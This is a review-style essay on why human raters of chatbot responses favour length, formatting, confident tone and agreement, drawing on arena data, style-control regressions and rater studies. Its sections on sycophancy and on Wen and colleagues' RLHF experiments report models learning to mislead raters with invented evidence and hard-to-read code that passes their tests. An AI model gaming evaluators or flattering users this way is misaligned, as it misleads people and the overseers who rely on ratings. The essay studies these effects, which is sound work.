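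Chatbot users typically see one response, while raters see two. A rater may therefore give a strong grade based on a difference that a user wouldn't notice, such as eight bullet points instead of five. The same applies to some differences in substance, such as a fourth example where three were enough. A wrong date is a difference of kind for a rater who recognises it, so on Hsee and Zhang's account, seeing the responses side by side shouldn't exaggerate it. If their account applies to AI responses, side-by-side grading would make differences of degree look larger relative to errors. However, none of these experiments used AI responses, and whether a response has headings, rather than how many it has, might also be a difference of kind.

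### Feeling sure for poor reasons

People can be more confident than their evidence justifies, so a rater with little to go on may not feel unsure or give a cautious grade. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) offers a theory of why. As summarized in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001), the theory is that people attend too much to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is.

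Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, treat the strength of evidence as the proportion of a sample that favours one option. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone has to guess which side. Four heads in five tosses is 80% heads, and makes heads 77% likely to be the favoured side. Twenty heads in 33 tosses is only 61% heads, but makes heads 94% likely to be the favoured side because there are more tosses. Someone who goes by the proportion will feel surer after the five tosses, even though they have less reason to.

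An elaborate layout is like the four heads in five tosses. It is striking, but it is weak evidence of whether the date is right. The short response's remark that a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year is much better evidence, at least for someone who can confirm it, but it is much easier to overlook.

People also tend to look for evidence on only one side. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer and then write a reason for it, a reason against it or one of each. People's confidence moved closer to how often they were right only when they wrote a reason against their chosen answer. Developers sometimes ask raters to justify their choices. This result suggests that asking what is wrong with the preferred response would moderate their grades more.

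People are usually more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) argues that this is partly because the popular answer to most general-knowledge questions is also the correct one. On questions that most people got wrong, those who gave the popular wrong answer were more confident than those who gave the right one. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern when people compared things by eye, and Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar evidence from various tasks.

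*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that people call to mind a few considerations and feel confident when these support the same answer. Suppose 70% of the available considerations favour the wrong answer, and each person thinks of three and follows the majority. About 78% of people will choose the wrong answer. All three considerations will agree for 44% of them, but for only 12.5% of the people who choose the right answer. The people who are wrong will therefore be more confident on average, even though everyone reasoned in the same way.

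Many people would first think that February 1900 had 29 days. The year is divisible by 4, and the long response explains that rule and looks thorough. These reasons all support the same answer, but they aren't independent checks on it.

Confidence differs from strength of preference, since a rater can be certain that one response is slightly better. The two probably overlap in practice, because it would be odd to grade a response "much better" while doubting which one is better. Koriat's findings are therefore another reason not to treat raters' agreement on strong grades in HelpSteer3 as a sign of correctness, since people would also confidently agree on questions that mislead most of them.

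### Finding the error or missing it

A rater sees headings without trying, but notices an error only by knowing the fact, checking it or spotting a contradiction. An explanation based on this difference might be called the detection account of strong preferences. A rater who finds the error has a decisive reason to strongly prefer the other response, but one who misses it can judge only by the other differences, such as the extra history, the layout and the tone.

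On this account, surface features should decide more comparisons when errors are harder to find, but it is less clear how strong the resulting preferences will be. A rater who believes that both responses are correct would naturally grade one "slightly better", so most strong grades would come from raters who found an error. Superficial differences would then produce weaker feelings than errors do, contrary to the suspicion that they produce the strongest. They could produce the strongest feelings if something made the surface difference seem larger, as side-by-side comparison might, or if raters mistook it for a difference in substance, as the students choosing a financial adviser mistook confidence for knowledge.

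The account assumes that raters often overlook part of what they are judging. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which recorded how 300 paid participants read 1,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. The text stayed blurred except where participants moved the mouse over it. Each participant judged ten pairs, choosing the more helpful response and then a reason from a short list, and three participants judged each pair.

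On average, participants paused the mouse on about 55% of the words in the responses. They probably read more than that, since readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the". They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response and skipped more towards the end, particularly in the response they went on to reject. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. So they often decided before they finished reading, and would have been more likely to miss an error in the last few lines than one at the top. Formatting might sometimes draw a rater's eye to a late error, such as the wrong date that the long February response gives in bold at the end.

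De Langis and colleagues suggest that participants often recognised the worse response early and saw no need to finish it. Stopping early is reasonable if they had found a serious mistake, but an unattractive opening could also have put them off a correct response. We can't tell these cases apart from the recordings, which show only where people stopped reading.

Participants returned to something they had already read in 54% of comparisons. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% read the chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. If so, participants were mostly confirming a choice, like the people in the 1980 experiment who wrote down a supporting reason and became no better at judging how likely they were to be right. But participants may instead have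 made up their minds during the second reading.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often. Both groups covered about the same amount of the text, 58% for those who agreed and 57% for those who didn't. This similarity seems to count against the detection account, because raters who skim should miss more errors and so disagree more with careful readers. But it is also compatible with the account, because raters can agree when the same layout attracts them all.

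A direct test would need errors planted at known places, versions of each response with and without formatting, and a grade from every rater. De Langis and colleagues had none of these, because they were studying reading habits and recorded only which response won. Their method may also have changed those habits. Some pilot participants complained that using the mouse slowed them down, and people who find reading laborious may give up sooner. But the responses averaged fewer than 150 words, so participants had much less to skip than they would in a page-long answer.

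## Length and formatting in choices between responses

Most of the evidence on whether people choose longer or more heavily formatted responses comes from arenas. These are public websites where visitors type a request, receive responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Arenas collect far more comparisons than any laboratory, and they use visitors' own requests. But nobody controls how the two responses differ, so the model that uses the most headings may also give the most accurate answers.

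### How style control works

In 2024 the best-known arena was Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS. Some users thought it ranked the small model GPT-4o-mini too high and Anthropic's Claude models too low. In response, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much measured surface features contribute to votes.

An arena normally fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two responses:

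P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, z is how much longer A's response is than B's, and γ is a coefficient for length. Headings, lists and bold type each have their own z and γ. The regression finds the scores and coefficients that together best fit the votes.

It can separate a model's score from its style because no model writes the same way every time. If A beats B about equally often whether its response is longer or shorter, γ is near zero and A's wins still count toward its score. If A wins mainly when its response is longer, γ accounts for some of those wins and A's score falls.

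LMSYS divided each difference by the two responses' total, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short response. Responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while responses of 520 and 500 give 0.02. LMSYS then standardised the results, so each coefficient describes a difference of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference for that feature.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. A coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models have equal scores, the model whose response is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%. If its response instead had one standard deviation more lists, it would win less than 51% of the time.

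Those figures depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold type to 0.056. Long responses tend to contain more lists and bold type, so when length is left out, those two coefficients include part of the association between length and winning.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and another small model, Grok-2-mini, from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

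Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the version without style control became the default for search, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that the version with style control was already the default for chat. In May 2026, Arena began using the same method to correct for some voters favouring the response on the left and some favouring models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

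Raw win rates can show a strong association with length. In an arena built into a chat application, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other response and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These rates also reflect whatever else the more long-winded models did better.

Scale AI also found that users favoured heavier formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time can influence the vote even though it isn't part of the response. However, the slower models may also have given better responses.

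Formatting can also vary for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. OpenAI's interface often delivered o3's responses to Scale AI as plain text, while rival models' responses had headings and bullet points. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from 9th place to 5th, but adjusting for length and loading time as well returned it to 9th.

### 137,000 French votes

The most detailed analysis of this kind is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Its main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 French-language votes with a clear winner, across 116 models. The researchers measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, because some conversations continued afterwards.

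Besides formatting and length, Zilinskas and colleagues measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. For variety, they divided the number of different words by the total number of words within a moving window of 50 words, then averaged the results. This makes the measure almost independent of length, whereas the same ratio for a whole text falls as the text gets longer because words start to repeat.

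Each figure below is the percentage increase in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, controlling for which models wrote the responses. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
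| Headings | 22.3 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Lists | 16.8 | 6.6 | 1.7* |
| Emoji | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Code blocks | 4.8 | 0.8* | 2.4 |
| Length | – | – | 8.3 |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8 |

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so these percentages are larger than the changes in win rate. In an otherwise even contest, a 27% increase in the odds means winning 56% of the time, and an 11% increase means winning just under 53% of the time.

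Bold type's association shrinks by more than half when the regression includes the other features, and the association for lists nearly disappears. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because bold type's association was 20.4% on those same votes when the regression included only formatting. Responses with lists also tend to have headings, bold type and more words, and we can't tell from the votes which of these users liked. Length mattered more than bold type in LMSYS's regression and less in this one, but the two studies scaled their features differently, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable.

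Vocabulary variety has the largest figure in the last column, although nobody can see it at a glance, which counts against the idea that votes simply follow whatever stands out most on the page. It is less clear whether variety is a surface feature. A writer can vary the wording without adding a claim, but a more specific response also needs a wider vocabulary. Excluding capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, reduced the figure only to 13.3%, but specialised terms could still account for some of it.

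Length was much more strongly associated with winning among short responses. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning for responses below the median length, and 6.3% higher odds for those above it. Users may have wanted more complete answers, since a short response is more likely to have left something out. But an extra paragraph is also easier to notice beside a short response than beside a long one, as the salience formula would predict.

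The link with bold type was positive in all 14 subjects, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, though the estimates for some of the smaller groups were very uncertain. When the researchers grouped requests by task instead, only translation had a negative estimate, and that could be due to chance. Bold type can help readers find the main point of an explanation but has little use in a translation.

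Users could also continue the conversation before voting, and about 11% did. In the full regression, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single message and 3.1% higher odds after several. The increase associated with headings fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The increases for length (10.9% to 7.7%) and vocabulary variety (16.2% to 13.7%) fell much less, and those changes could be due to chance.

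Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure influences voters most when they have little else to judge by. After several messages, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This resembles Petty and Cacioppo's account of persuasion, in which people rely on simple cues when they can't or don't examine the arguments. But users decided whether to continue a conversation, and those who did may have had different requests or cared more about the result. The researchers propose randomly adding or removing formatting in both short and long conversations to test whether conversation length makes the difference.

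### Why adjustment did not bring rankings closer to outside tests

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

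Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they already expect GPT-5.3 to do well. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for a more independent check. They reasoned that if style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely with ability tests that don't depend on votes. They compared the rankings with seven such tests, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

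The broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had a correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 with the ranking adjusted for everything. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it in six. Given the number of models, all of these changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

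One likely reason is that better models also format more. The average amount of formatting in a model's responses correlated with its raw rating at 0.60. If some of that formatting comes with clearer and more complete responses, removing the credit for formatting also removes some credit for ability. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the voters whose choices produced the ratings may have rewarded formatting for its own sake.

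The tests may also have been a poor match for the votes. Several measure advanced mathematics, science or programming, while the largest group of classified requests on Compar:IA asked for explanations. A ranking could become a better guide to the quality of explanations without agreeing more closely with the results of a mathematics test.

The comparisons were also small. Each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the Epoch index included neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508. The results therefore don't show that style control makes rankings worse, but developers can't assume the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

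### The Llama 4 episode

Developers have a commercial reason to care about these rankings, and they can tailor a model to them. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick, which anyone could download. A different, experimental version of Maverick ranked high on LMArena. It was still among the ten highest-scoring models in an example that accompanied *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's later release of its ranking code.

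LMArena then said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, promised to add the downloadable version and changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site removes a model tested before release if the public version differs.

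Surface features statistically explain at least part of the experimental model's success. It was one of the models that dropped in the rankings when Arena extended style control to include emoji and emotional tone.

In September 2025, the downloadable Maverick tied for last among 13 models on Scale AI's arena, and it was last outright before any adjustment for style. This result isn't directly comparable to the experimental model's, because Scale AI's arena had different users and newer competitors, including GPT-5. Meta may also have changed more than the experimental model's style. The episode is good evidence that a developer can prepare a special version of a model to please voters, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from presentation.

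### Studies that found little or nothing

Outside the arenas, some studies have found that length hardly matters. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of about 169,000 comparisons. The chosen responses averaged 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones, which they call a consistent but modest bias. Politeness and positive sentiment had almost no correlation with being chosen.

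An average can hide larger effects that cancel out. If the chosen response were 50 words longer for half of the requests and 44 words shorter for the other half, the average difference would also be three words. The same study contains a hint of something like this. Oprea and Bâra trained reward models with and without length as a separate input, and adding length raised the share of pairs that their best model ranked correctly from 72% to 75%. So length may help predict a choice when a model can combine it with what the response says, even though it predicts little alone.

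Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. When people instead scored single responses from 1 to 7, responses that received a 3 averaged 49.7 words and those that received a 7 averaged 48.3.

Every response in that study came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, so a preference for length can't be a preference for a better model that happens to write more. But Bansal and colleagues capped the responses at 128 tokens, so none could be much longer than a paragraph. The median response on Compar:IA had 691 tokens, and Scale AI's largest differences in length were many times longer than any response in the study. Bansal and colleagues point out that their result doesn't mean people never prefer longer responses.

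Even on Compar:IA, length and language did little to help predict individual votes. A regression with only the models' identities and formatting picked the winner in 63.5% of contests. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding all the measures of language raised it to 64.2%. A feature can be clearly associated with winning on average across 127,000 votes and still be of little use in predicting any one of them.

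### When longer responses are also fuller

None of these studies can establish why a longer response won. Suppose users always choose the response that covers more of what they asked, and care about nothing else. If the longer response covers more in 80 comparisons out of 100, it will win 80 times. A regression that includes length but not coverage will then give length a large coefficient, although users don't care about length itself. Style control would then deduct credit that the models had earned by being thorough.

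Giving each model its own score accounts for some models being more thorough than others on average, but not for the same model covering one request well and another badly. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a response longer and also more likely to be right.

The coefficient for length can also be too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, long responses will contain more mistakes, and users who notice the mistakes will reject them. The coefficient could then be zero even if users liked length for its own sake, which is another reason to be cautious about the studies that found no effect.

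More votes won't remove either error, because both come from something nobody measured. An analyst could add expert judgments of each response's correctness and completeness to the regression, but arenas receive too many requests on too many subjects for experts to judge more than a sample. The alternative is to use counterfactual pairs, in which only the length or the formatting differs. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas run them.

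Such trials would settle whether length and formatting change which response wins, but not whether they make anyone feel strongly about the choice. In most arenas, the closest voters can come to showing how strong their preference is is to declare a tie, and Zilinskas and colleagues excluded ties from their analysis, as earlier work on style control had done. The remaining binary votes record only which response each voter preferred.

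## Confidence, tone and agreement against correctness

Nobody checks most of the winning responses in an arena for errors. Some researchers have instead used responses whose correctness they knew or could check, to see how raters react when a confident or agreeable response is wrong. They recorded raters' choices, ratings of single responses or confidence in an answer. None of them analysed how much better raters thought the winning response was, so their results mainly show which responses raters prefer.

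### Errors in a confident voice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added a hidden instruction about tone. In one version, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another, to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

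| Instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors in these responses about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, compared with less than twice as often in cautious responses. Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of responses written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in complex language.

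The researchers' figures are rough. They divided their 300 responses among five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence is firmer that crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers' own checks gave no sign that the errors had become rarer.

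The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60p for each pair of responses, and median pay in the study was over £13 an hour, which suggests a typical worker spent less than three minutes on two responses and a list of possible errors.

One cause may be the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects ratings of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they showed raters responses that the same model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant didn't make the responses less factually accurate, but raters marked them as containing more factual errors. A confident tone could instead improve the overall impression, and with it the accuracy rating. The confidence heuristic that students applied to financial advisers would have the same result.

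A separate group rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, and the cautious responses received the lowest ratings. These ratings give more detail than a simple vote would, but they don't establish that assertiveness raised them, because good responses may also sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues didn't examine whether the largest gaps between paired responses came from differences in tone.

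They did estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating, using an earlier set of 900 responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. This result fits the detection account, in which a fault lowers the rating only if the rater notices it, because a refusal is an obvious failure of substance. The raters weren't the people who had marked the errors, so many of them may not have noticed the factual mistakes.

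### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the person asking about February 1900 adds, "I'm fairly sure it was 29." A response that confirms this is wrong but agreeable, and researchers call a model's tendency to give such responses sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues carried out the best-known early study of it in 2023. Lee (2026) recounts their findings in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay on agreeable chatbots. Both people and reward models favoured responses that matched the user's opinion, and raters chose well-written sycophantic responses over correct ones in a non-negligible share of cases. These results show which response was preferred, but not how strongly.

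The test with human raters was somewhat artificial. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive the participants. The result shows that people can prefer a persuasive falsehood, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would offer one.

Agreement also isn't strictly a surface feature, since confirming a wrong date changes what the response claims. Raters who prefer the agreeable response may already have believed the false claim before reading either response. Their preference may therefore reflect something other than correctness without showing that they care more about presentation than content.

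Hall and Hart (2026) studied chatbots' agreement with users on problems that usually had no factually correct answer. According to Lee, they asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

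Each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody compared two responses or rated how strongly they preferred one. The differences in liking are between groups, and Lee reports which group scored higher but not by how much. Feeling that one has learned something is also a weak measure of learning, as the students who watched the fluent lecturer showed. Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone later made a better decision. The conversations covered one subject and took place once, so people might come to like a challenging chatbot more with longer use.

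Lee argues that default chatbots are agreeable because people reward agreement, and cites the user ratings behind a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Hall and Hart's experiment is compatible with that explanation but doesn't test it, because they didn't vary the default model's training.

Larger experiments on personal advice had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng reports that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though those models distorted their judgment. Participants who discussed a real conflict with such a model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model. Cheng also found that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than other people do in response to the same kinds of requests for advice.

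An earlier version of that work, Cheng (2025), notes that personal questions have no ground truth to compare a response with. Someone who prefers to hear that they were right to walk out of an argument may be mistaken about the argument, but this can't be looked up, as it could be if they preferred a response that gave the wrong date for an event.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that the researchers gave some participants a warmer, more informal chatbot and found that this made no difference to its influence. People's behaviour depended instead on whether the chatbot endorsed their actions. However, the researchers measured the advice's influence on participants, so a warm tone might still have affected which of two responses they would have chosen.

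### When people prefer a less human tone

Developers often make chatbots sound friendly on the assumption that users like it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite on average. They measured how human a text sounds by using an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely the text is to follow different opening words:

human-likeness = log [ P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said") ]

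A positive score means the text sounds more like something a person would say. "Hello!" has a positive score, and a string of computer code has a negative one. The measure uses only the first 300 characters, so it includes greetings and offers of help at the start of a response but not anything friendly at the end of a long one.

The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 texts, including five preference datasets. In all five, the preferred responses were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The largest gap was only about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries that includes many conversations about contested values. Greetings were an exception, with the preferred responses about 3% more human-like, though that difference could be due to chance.

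These comparisons of winning and losing responses measure only which one people chose, and the responses differed in more than tone. In one of the pairs that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, someone asks a chatbot how old it is. The losing response says it is 30, and the winning one explains that it is an AI and has no physical form. In another, the losing response to a programming question begins with a cheerful promise to help, while the winning one begins with a method. A rater who cared only about truth and usefulness would have chosen the less human-like response both times.

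In a follow-up study that came closer to isolating tone, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 requests where the two differed noticeably in tone. Three people judged each pair of responses. The less human-like response won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. The responses could still differ in content as well as tone.

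The participants' comments suggest that people may differ in how they react to a friendly tone. Some liked the original's responses because they were friendly and engaging. Others found the pleasantries wordy, or objected to a machine implying it was sorry. The dislike of pleasantries is also some evidence against the idea that people always prefer longer responses, since cutting a greeting makes a response shorter.

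People can prefer both less human-like language and confident answers. Cheng and colleagues collected examples of human-like responses from earlier research, including "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" in answer to a question about the capital of Malawi. The less human-like version states the answer without hedging. Someone who picked that version could be rejecting the conversational tone, the uncertainty or both.

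Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot made users less sceptical, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (reported for Penn State University by McVerry, 2026, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They measured trust but not which of two responses people would choose, and people may trust a conversational chatbot without preferring its responses.

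### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In these studies, researchers mostly used existing responses or told a model what tone to adopt. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from human approval without being told to mislead. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question with two possible answers about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose one answer and argued for it, and the reader had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. This was too little time to read the whole passage, so readers had to search it or trust the argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions with known answers.

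Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for reading, one based on careful judgments of arguments like these and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they gave a reward when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. This reward matched raters' judgments almost as well as the raters matched one another.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
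|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved of their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly any more correct. In the first reading condition, raters made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

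Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters also became less accurate, so a few gullible participants can't account for the averages. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

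Training changed the substance of the answers as well as their style. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence, kept their arguments consistent and avoided obvious fallacies. In the February example, the equivalent would be a made-up quotation from an almanac confirming that the month had 29 days. Much of the effect therefore came from false claims that raters couldn't check in the time they had.

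The programs even became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students couldn't easily follow them and had to rely on tests. One program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find. Being hard to read helped the later program by hiding its mistake, although people often favour clearer text.

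Raters gave their confidence that each answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, they were 100% confident in more of its wrong answers to reading questions. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in 75% ratings, perhaps because programmers know how easily they can miss a bug. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, since the payments discouraged people from choosing 50%.

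This is the closest these experiments come to measuring how strongly people feel. It shows that people can give an extreme grade to a wrong answer, so an extreme grade doesn't always mean a rater has found a decisive fact. But raters saw one answer at a time, so their confidence doesn't show how strongly they would have preferred that answer to another.

### Comparisons by clinicians

People who know a subject should be harder to mislead. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries chose the better of two responses to a medical question. The clinicians didn't know which of 13 models had written each response. They also scored responses from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically important problem.

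Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. For 5,168 comparisons, they had both a clinician's choice and the same clinician's scores. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response scored higher than, the same as or lower than the rejected one.

| Quality | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 |
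| Clinical reasoning | 58.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7 | 41.3 | 4.0 |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the comparisons in which the chosen response had no advantage, including the 19.8% in which it was no better on any of these qualities. But the table also has evidence that clinicians favoured substance. When the accuracy scores differed, clinicians chose the response they considered more accurate about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was about 93%. When two responses are equally accurate and safe, choosing the clearer one is reasonable.

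That agreement may be inflated because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who liked a response for its layout might also have scored it as more accurate. Having independent experts score each response without seeing the clinician's choice would avoid this problem.

The researchers also tested how well different qualities predicted the choice, using a measure of fit that is 0 when a set of qualities doesn't help and approaches 1 when the set predicts every choice. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, so Elhassan and colleagues say that surface features explain slightly more. But completeness is a matter of substance, since a response that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction lacks important content. Without separate figures for length, clarity and completeness, the comparison doesn't show whether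 presentation outweighed content.

The two sets also overlap heavily, since all the features together scored only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two sets' separate scores. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety scores improved the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the other set improved it by about 0.14. Complete and clear responses were often also accurate, so much of what predicted the choices can't be credited to either set alone.

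Preferred responses tended to be longer, but long responses were more than twice as likely as short ones to fail on harmlessness (49.7% against 22.6%) and accuracy (49.6% against 24.1%). Among short responses, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among long responses, that correlation was 0.01. The correlation between preference and harmlessness was 0.25 for short responses and −0.14 for long ones.

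In direct comparisons, clinicians rarely chose the response they had scored lower, which suggests that they weren't choosing long, dangerous responses over short, safe ones. More likely, difficult cases produce both long responses and errors. Failures were also more common when the case description was long. And the correlations compare only about a dozen models, which weren't all tested on the same cases. Some had to interpret heart tracings, a task on which 86.9% of accuracy scores indicated a failure.

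As in the arenas, clinicians recorded which response they preferred but not how strongly. Scores from −2 to 2 give the size of a difference in accuracy, but a clinician might consider one response much more accurate and still prefer it only slightly. *Preferred, Not Safer* is therefore evidence about what experts choose, and is fairly reassuring when they see a difference in accuracy, but it doesn't show what they feel strongly about.

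### Incentives, sources and checking

Incentives, like expertise, might make correctness count for more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested incentives in experiments with 3,132 participants. They chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With the advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

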